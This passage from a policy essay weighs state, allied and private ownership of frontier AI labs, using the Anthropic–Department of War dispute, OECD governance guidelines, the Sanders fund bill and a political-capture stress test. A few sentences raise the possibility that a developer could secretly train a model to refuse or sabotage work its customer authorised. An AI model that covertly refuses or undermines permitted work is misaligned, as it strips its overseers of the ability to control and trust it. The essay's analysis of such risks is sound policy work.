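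Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Allied countries shared the cost of the F-35 and received technology and contracts in return. Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Allied project led by the US | One country's project | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
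| Easy to set up | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Unlikely to cause a conflict | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Unlikely to provoke a race | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Careful about testing | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Widely accepted as fair | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Protected against theft | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The ranks for private and national projects each add up to 16, and those for the allied project add up to 10. Belfield doesn't total the ranks, which are judgements rather than measurements. Still, they place private and national projects close together overall, and Belfield sees large problems with both. A national project does worst on misuse because it gives one government great power, which a leader could use to undermine democracy. In an allied project, several governments could restrain one another.

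An allied project also comes last on feasibility, and Belfield concedes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. The allies have some bargaining power because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips. But the United States could threaten to withdraw its military protection, so that power may be smaller than it looks.

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed keeping the labs private and letting citizens and governments around the world buy shares in them, including rivals such as China. He calls this model open global investment. The host government would still regulate the labs and could block dangerous releases, but it would promise never to nationalise them. Bostrom hopes that powerful investors everywhere would defend the arrangement because they owned part of the labs, and that rivals with a share of the profits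 would race a little less hard.

Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than American public ownership. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity, shared a lab equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. For worldwide share ownership it is probably 0.90 to 0.92.

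The comparison reverses if only Americans are counted. Equal public ownership would give a coefficient of 0, whereas the richest 1% of Americans own about 54% of the country's listed shares. The argument therefore depends on whether "the public" means a nation or the world. It also fails to separate money from control. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares, but its founders keep a majority of the general votes.

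### What the Department of War asked for

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War is the best available test of these arguments, because a frontier lab refused to give a government what it wanted. Most of what follows comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

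US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once the department had it.

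In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude for a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws don't address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

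The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The disagreement was over who decides. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

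Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later remarked that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Belfield had argued in 2024 that the Act mainly lets the government have its orders filled first. Hegseth never used the Act, so it remains unsettled whether it could also force a company to drop its terms.

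Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowed six months for the changeover, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with it. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal label followed on 3 March, under a law Congress wrote to keep hostile saboteurs out of military systems. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

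### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what one of the laws allows. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

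In Washington, an appeals court upheld the label under the second law on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work it considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

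The evidence in California makes sabotage look unlikely, because the department tests each new model before using it. But testers can miss things, and a company could train its next model to refuse certain work. This worry applies to every outside developer and is one of the better arguments for a government to build its own model, though citizens have the same reason to worry about a model their government trained.

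By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

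Anthropic's refusal probably didn't deny the military much. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break.

### If the state had owned the lab

If Anthropic had been a state lab, Hegseth would have told its director to delete the two bans, and a director who refused would have lost the job. The government would have held the residual control rights, so there would have been no contract to negotiate, no deadline, no blacklisting and no lawsuit. If the order had been secret, the public might never have heard of it.

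The director would also have had less freedom to complain. Judge Lin protected Anthropic as a private critic of the government, but since 2006 the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

Some people would call this the right outcome, because voters chose the president and can replace him, but they can't replace Amodei. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Sitaraman and Pascal use the same reasoning in their complaint about Starlink. Anyone who objects to Musk's veto over a Ukrainian attack but welcomes Amodei's veto over surveillance probably agrees with Amodei about surveillance rather than with the principle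 that companies should have vetoes.

If Congress had written careful rules for AI surveillance, "all lawful uses" would be a reasonable demand. Until it does, a private lab's refusal is one of the few checks available. It is a weak check, because the company's managers may give in and the customer can go to a competitor.

A small public stake would have changed little. The blacklisting put contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more at risk. If it had cost Anthropic's shareholders $1 billion, a government with a 5% stake would have lost $50 million, too little to deter a secretary of war. A chartered corporation might have done better if its charter listed the forbidden uses and gave its board the right to go to court.

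### Owner, regulator, customer and prosecutor

In 2026 the US government was Anthropic's customer, a regulator with influence over its releases, and its potential prosecutor, while the president was discussing public stakes in AI companies. Each role is legitimate by itself, but officials may misuse the powers of one to win a dispute in another. In the California court's view, Hegseth did this when he took a power meant for stopping sabotage and used it against Anthropic, which had rejected his contract terms.

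A government may be too gentle with a lab it owns, whereas it may be too harsh with one it argues with. Fining a state lab moves money from one public account to another, and putting its director on trial embarrasses the ministers who made the appointment.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, owned the country's nuclear weapons plants from 1947, and later also promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. While it tested bombs in Nevada in the 1950s, it assured people living downwind that the fallout was not dangerous. A federal judge found the government negligent in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the government is generally immune from lawsuits over policy judgements. Congress split up the commission in 1974 to separate regulation from promotion, but did not approve compensation for people who had lived downwind until 1990.

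A government that owns one lab while regulating its competitors would also be tempted to regulate in its own lab's favor. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, over a reported way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaw too limited to justify this, and the government published no evidence. The Cairo Review found it unclear who had the authority to decide, and noted reports that Amazon's cloud business had raised the concern. If the government had been offering a rival model, outsiders would have had no way to tell whether it was protecting the public or its own product.

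### Speed and secrecy

Courts, auditors and elections take years to work. The bribery at Petrobras lasted at least eight years before the police exposed it. Eight years ago OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-2, and by Belfield's figures GPT-4, released four years after GPT-2, used 10,000 times as much computing power. A scheme that lasted as long as the one at Petrobras could outlive several generations of models. Judge Lin ruled on Anthropic's case six months after Trump's order, just as the changeover period he had set ran out. She had temporarily blocked most of the measures in March, but the label under the second law stayed in force and the military went on removing Claude.

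The pace of AI development also makes it harder for a government to oversee a developer it owns. If a ministry had to approve each training run, the developer could fall behind within a year, so a government that wants to stay at the frontier has good reason to exempt it from ordinary procedures. But auditors rely on those procedures to find out what the developer is doing.

Secrecy may matter more, because outsiders can check a broadcaster's news or a public AI assistant for bias, but not a model that only the military uses. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, was a separate model with looser terms. Even Anthropic knew little about how the military used it. After a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, Amodei said in June that the company didn't know whether Claude had played any part.

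Parliaments also learn little about secret state projects. Only a few leaders of Congress knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman, then vice president, didn't learn what it was until he became president. In the Anthropic case, the department gave its reasons in a four-page memo, and the company saw the papers behind its designation only after it had sued. A state lab would have had no obvious way to sue, and it might be that no one outside the government would have known the papers existed.

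The word "lawful" is also a weaker limit when the government interprets the law in secret. From 2006 the NSA collected the phone records of millions of Americans with the approval of a court that met behind closed doors. The congressional intelligence committees knew, but the public did not learn of it until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the documents. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

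## Which rules would keep a public AI developer independent and accountable?

Countries had to balance independence against accountability in state-owned railways, banks and oil companies long before AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has turned their experience into guidelines.

### What the OECD expects of an owner

The OECD (2024) guidelines on state-owned enterprises, first adopted in 2005, are not binding and take no position on whether a state should own a particular business. They address two opposite failures. Ministers may interfere for political reasons until nobody knows who is responsible for the results, or they may pay so little attention that managers run the company in their own interest.

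The OECD advises governments to set a state-owned company's goals and leave its management to others. Ministers should state publicly what they expect, and change those expectations only when the company's mission has fundamentally changed. The board should have the power to hire and fire the chief executive. Politicians who can affect the company's business should stay off its board, and former ones should wait before joining it. A single office should exercise the state's ownership rights where possible, so that directors don't get conflicting instructions from several ministries.

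The OECD recommendation that matters most for AI is to have one part of government own a company and another regulate it. Otherwise, the same office could own one AI developer and write the rules for that developer and its competitors. The OECD also recommends separating the office that holds the shares from any ministry that is a major customer or supplier of the company. In the United States, the Treasury could hold the shares and another agency could regulate the models, while the Department of War would be an ordinary customer.

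The OECD also says that states shouldn't exempt their companies from laws that bind competitors, and that people should be able to sue both the company and the state as its owner. Those two rules would remove much of the legal immunity that a US federal developer would otherwise have.

However, the guidelines cover businesses that sell things, and generally leave out non-profit work and ordinary government functions. A developer that sold subscriptions would fall under them, but a lab that gave its models away or worked mainly for the army probably wouldn't. To bind such a lab, a legislature would have to write the same rules into the lab's charter.

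### Legal form

In 2023, Poland's culture minister dismissed the heads of public television by treating the broadcaster as an ordinary company and acting as its shareholder. A public developer would be safer as a corporation with its own statute that lists the minister's powers and allows no others. However, special statutes can bring special privileges. The OECD prefers that state firms take standard legal forms, and that these let creditors press their claims.

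The statute also has to survive the next election. Reformers have proposed ways to make the BBC's charter harder to change. *Our BBC* (Padania, Perry and Curtis, 2026), a report for the think tank Demos, proposes a new model of governance, which Documentary magazine describes as a permanent charter with constitutional safeguards and guaranteed funding. An article in The Political Quarterly proposes requiring a two-thirds majority in both houses of Parliament to change the BBC's status, mission or governance.

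In Britain a two-thirds rule would be weaker than it sounds, because an ordinary act of Parliament can override an earlier one. A 2011 law required two-thirds of the House of Commons to call an early election. In 2019 a government that couldn't get two-thirds passed a short law by simple majority and held the election. A government would still have to override a two-thirds rule in public, which would give opponents time to organise.

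A permanent charter also locks in any mistakes in it. A mission written around today's chatbots could be out of date within five years. It would make sense to entrench the rules about who can dismiss whom, and let Parliament revise the developer's tasks in the usual way.

### Appointing and dismissing the board

Public broadcasters did best when their chief executives had long terms and could not be dismissed over programmes. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is meant to give similar protection to the commission that would vote the public's shares.

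The president, with the Senate's consent, would appoint seven commissioners to serve five-year terms inside the Treasury. No more than four could belong to one party. They couldn't own shares in a large AI company, have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or join one for five years after leaving. These rules guard well against capture by the labs.

They guard less well against capture by politicians. Under the bill, the president would have to choose from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three. Senator Bernie Sanders's office described the lists as bipartisan, but the minority party would be consulted on only five of the seats and could not submit any names. The terms aren't staggered, so the whole commission would come up for renewal every five years. Since a presidential term lasts four, about four presidents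 in five could replace all seven members in a single term.

The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president normally fills two seats in a four-year term. But long terms also protect a defeated government's appointees, as they did in Hungary.

The bill would let the president dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same restriction for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) reported. The president can now dismiss that agency's commissioners at will.

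The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* may or may not apply to the Sanders commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer protect members of commissions that use executive power from being removed without cause. The Court said that executive power includes carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The Sanders commission would issue no regulations and sue nobody, so its lawyers could argue that it was only an investor. But it would use its votes to make private companies follow goals set by Congress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a libertarian critique, calls the arrangement "an entirely new regulatory regime". If judges agreed that the commission was regulating companies, its members would lose their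 protection from removal.

Congress could also require a quorum, or a supermajority for every decision. If the Sanders commission needed five votes to act, the four members of one party couldn't act alone. If it also needed five members present, the president couldn't get round that by dismissing the other three. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can stop an agency from acting at all. If the commission were paralysed, it couldn't vote its shares, and the private shareholders would run the labs as they do now.

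On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Attaching a public developer or fund to the central bank might therefore help keep it independent, but nobody knows whether a new body would inherit the exception. The dissenting justices complained that the majority hadn't explained how much the Federal Reserve could change before losing it. A 2025 bill to study an American sovereign wealth fund would house its 25-member commission at the Federal Reserve to keep the commission independent, according to Rep. McGarvey's office (2025).

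### Money

A public AI developer needs income that politicians can't easily cut. Congress took back money it had promised to public broadcasters two years ahead, and British ministers froze the BBC's licence fee. An essay published by Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, proposes a British AI Corporation that would receive only seed money from the state and earn most of its income from users. The model is the early BBC, which took a share of the price of every radio sold and therefore had to make programmes that people wanted.

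Income from users frees a public AI developer from relying on the treasury, but it also brings back some of the incentives of a private lab. A developer funded by subscriptions would have reason to release models early and keep people talking to them.

An endowment avoids both problems. Deegan's *Public Media 2028* proposes a permanent fund of £20 billion for independent public-service news in Britain. If it paid out 4% a year, it would provide £800 million. At the same rate, a frontier developer would need an endowment of $125 billion to match what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Once a government had handed over that much, it would have little power over a developer that spent it badly.

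The Sanders bill pays for its commission out of the fund itself, so Congress couldn't use the annual budget to cut off the commission's money. It also bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, which guards against a soft budget constraint. The bill doesn't allow payouts to the public that would require the fund to sell shares, so the commission would keep its votes. But the payouts would then have to come from dividends, which may be years away.

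For their "Airbus for AI", Tan and colleagues want clear milestones and a planned shutdown if the company misses them. This is a good way to counter governments' habit of keeping failing firms alive. But a hostile minister could use it as a pretext to close a developer whose model gave unwelcome answers, so someone other than the minister should judge whether the company has met its milestones.

Both proposals may conflict with the OECD's financial rules. Under these rules, a state-owned enterprise shouldn't get data, land or other inputs on better terms than its rivals, except as payment for a public service. Chatham House's essay proposes giving the British AI Corporation preferential access to public computing power, and Tan and colleagues would consider preferential access to public data and computing. Either could be legitimate if the state defined the service, such as a free assistant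 for schools, and published its cost.

### Regulators and auditors

The record of the US Atomic Energy Commission is a good reason to separate the owner from the regulator, as the OECD advises. The drawback is friction, since one part of the state has to investigate and perhaps fine another.

After *Slaughter*, this separation would also offer less protection in the United States than elsewhere. If the president can dismiss the heads of both the agency that owns the developer and the agency that regulates it, the regulator isn't independent of the owner. Congress could respond by letting the states apply their own AI laws to a federal developer and by letting people sue it for harm, because the president can't dismiss state officials or federal judges.

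Even a good regulator needs information. The OECD wants state firms to publish as much as companies listed on a stock exchange, and to have an independent outside audit each year in addition to any checks by the state's own auditors. The Sanders commission would have to publish every shareholder vote at least quarterly and report once a year on the main positions its representatives take on company boards, leaving out confidential business information.

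A financial audit can't show whether a model has come to favour the government more. To let outsiders check, a public developer would have to publish the document that describes how its model should behave, with the date and author of every change. It should also publish any instruction it receives from a minister. Britain already does something similar with spending. A ministry's top official who thinks a project is a waste of money can demand a written order from the minister, which the government normally publishes.

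Auditors would also need to test the model itself, including versions that are not yet public. A statute could let them publish without the redactions that private labs can require, pay them from a separate fund, and give a few of them clearance for secret work. But each additional person with access would give foreign spies another way to reach the model, and the public would still have to trust the auditors on anything classified.

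### Citizens chosen by lot

Parliaments tend to divide board seats between parties, and governments tend to appoint their friends. Several BBC reformers therefore propose giving some power to people chosen at random.

Under the Demos plan, a citizens' panel, refreshed every 12 months, would work with the BBC's board on how the broadcaster operates. A larger citizens' assembly would meet when someone proposed changing the BBC's mission, and would advise Parliament. In the interview *Sameer Padania on why the BBC needs radical reform*, Padania, a co-author of the Demos report, calls this "a democratic brake on major decisions". When a committee of MPs published its own plan for the BBC in October, Demos' *Cross-party MPs back a stronger, more independent BBC* (2026) replied that the public must have the final say.

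*Our Mutual Friend*, from Common Wealth, another British think tank, goes further and proposes making everyone in the country a member of the BBC. A council of 120 members, chosen by lot to resemble the population and mostly serving for a year, would hold its managers to account. Nobody could change the charter without the members' informed consent. Common Wealth says the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, has supported turning the BBC into a mutual, an organisation that its members own.

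A lottery is hard to rig in a party's favour. If 40% of voters support the governing party, its supporters have about a 1% chance of filling more than half of 120 randomly drawn seats. In a House of Commons election, a party with 40% of the vote can easily win more than half of the seats.

A panel like this could judge the political fairness of an AI developer's model better than any regulator. Every few months, its members could read answers to the same political questions from the public model and several private ones, without knowing which was which, and rate how fair each answer was. If opposition supporters began to rate the public model much lower than before while government supporters rated it higher, auditors would have reason to check whether the model had shifted in the government's favor.

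Ordinary people serving on a panel for a year would depend on staff to explain how training works, so whoever ran the staff could steer the panel. Members might also mark down a true answer because it was unpopular. A panel is therefore better suited to flagging problems than to deciding what the model should say.

### Private rivals

Many Italian viewers abandoned a slanted channel, and people could do the same with a slanted public model, but only if alternatives exist. A statute could prevent a state monopoly by denying the public developer exclusive rights and letting schools and public offices choose other models. The drawbacks are some duplicated work and pressure on the developer to release early.

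Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials would pick favourites. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, warns that the line between public and private decisions disappears when the government is regulator, customer and shareholder at once. Both objections are stronger against the Sanders bill than against a single public developer. The bill would give the same seven commissioners half of the votes in every large American AI company, so a user who distrusted one company's model would find those commissioners voting at the others too.

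Sanders's bill tries to limit this by forbidding the commission to vote its shares in ways that coordinate the behaviour of competing companies. But this could also prevent useful votes. If the commission thought a new kind of training was dangerous, the obvious step would be to vote for a pause at every lab on the same day, and a court might well call that coordination.

### A stress test

Suppose a new government takes office with an ordinary majority in the legislature. It obeys court rulings, but it wants the public model to describe its record more favorably before the next election. It needs someone with the authority to order the change and staff who will retrain the model, and it would prefer to keep the change secret.

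Under the national-lab plan of Schneier and Sanders, OpenAI and Anthropic would become government agencies. A new president could replace the head of the agency, who would tell the research director what to change in the models, all within weeks. Scientists could object, resign or leak, but civil-service pay might already have driven away those who found it easiest to leave. Congress would oversee the labs, but the president's party would control its committees. The plan's best protection is its call for transparent models. Local or regional bodies might own the computing centres, and one of them could keep running the older version of a model if it was openly available.

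Under the Sanders bill, a president who wanted control of the AI companies would start by dismissing commissioners, if the courts allowed it, or by waiting for their terms to end. Leaders of the president's party would draw up the lists of replacements, and the Senate would confirm them by simple majority. The three seats closed to the president's party could go to sympathetic independents. The commission would then choose about half of each company's directors. These directors could put goals such as public safety ahead of profit without being sued, but they couldn't outvote the other half. The president would therefore need help from the companies' managers, who might give it if they wanted government contracts or permission to release a model. This would take longer than capturing a national lab, but it could affect every large American model at once. The quarterly reports would show the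 commission's votes but not its members' private conversations with chief executives.

The British AI Corporation is harder to judge because Chatham House's essay doesn't cover who would appoint the board. If the government copied the BBC, ministers would choose the chair and several other members as seats became vacant. Ministers couldn't cut the corporation's budget, which would come from users. But its access to cheap public computing would depend on its keeping to its mission of fairness, honesty and creativity, and a minister who judged whether it did could threaten to withdraw that access. The essay also describes the corporation competing for government contracts, which ministers could award to someone else. A new government would probably need a year or more to get its way, and the existing board could refuse its demands.

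An Airbus for AI would spread control over several countries. Tan and colleagues want managers to make the commercial decisions, and they rule out permanent national quotas, which guarantee each country a share of the work whatever its abilities. One new government could do little to change the large shared model. But each country's national body would adapt that model to its own language and culture and run it for its citizens. The Swiss team's charter training suggests that this late stage is enough to change a model's values, so a government that controlled its national body could slant the version its own voters use. Other countries' versions would be unaffected, and comparing the slanted version with them would make the slant easier to spot.

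| Proposal | Quickest lever | Who could refuse | What the government couldn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| National labs | Replacing the head of the agency | Staff, by resigning or leaking | Copies of older models, if they are open |
| Sanders's commission | Replacing commissioners | The other half of each company's board | Foreign models and small companies |
| British AI Corporation | Access to public computing | Board members already in office | Private labs |
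| Airbus for AI | Control of the national body | Partner governments, for the shared model only | The shared model and other countries' versions |

The Competitive Enterprise Institute says the greatest danger is that AI becomes "aligned with political power", and the first row of the table supports that fear. But the American executive order on the neutrality of the models that agencies buy shows that a government can also pressure developers it doesn't own. The lowest-risk designs in the test let users compare a captured model with several others.

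### Independence from whom?

Most of the protections above restrict good ministers as well as bad ones. If nobody can dismiss a director over the model's answers about an election, a director who ignores a warning from safety testers may claim the same protection. Rules that prevent too much control can therefore lead to too little, and the OECD identifies both as failures.

One way to ease the tension between independence and accountability is to let outsiders block the developer's actions but not direct its work. A regulator with the power to block releases could keep a dangerous model from the public, but couldn't order the developer to praise the government. Officials could still abuse this power by holding up a safe model until the developer agrees to a favour. The regulator should therefore have to publish its reasons by a deadline, and the developer should be able to appeal to a court.

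Accountability can also differ by subject. Parliament and auditors should be able to question the director about spending, safety tests and contracts, and to punish failure. They should have full access to information about the model's political answers, but no power to order changes to them. Complaints about these answers could go to the board, and then to the citizens' panel. Some requests will be hard to classify. For example, a minister who asks for more caution about medical advice during an epidemic may be protecting lives or hiding a mistake.

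Strong independence also protects any loyalists whom an earlier government put on the board, as Hungary and Poland found after their elections. To make them removable, a charter could let two-thirds of the legislature dismiss the whole board, but only after a citizens' assembly chosen by lot had heard the evidence and agreed. Even a government with a landslide majority would then have to persuade people it hadn't picked, though it might still be able to change the charter.
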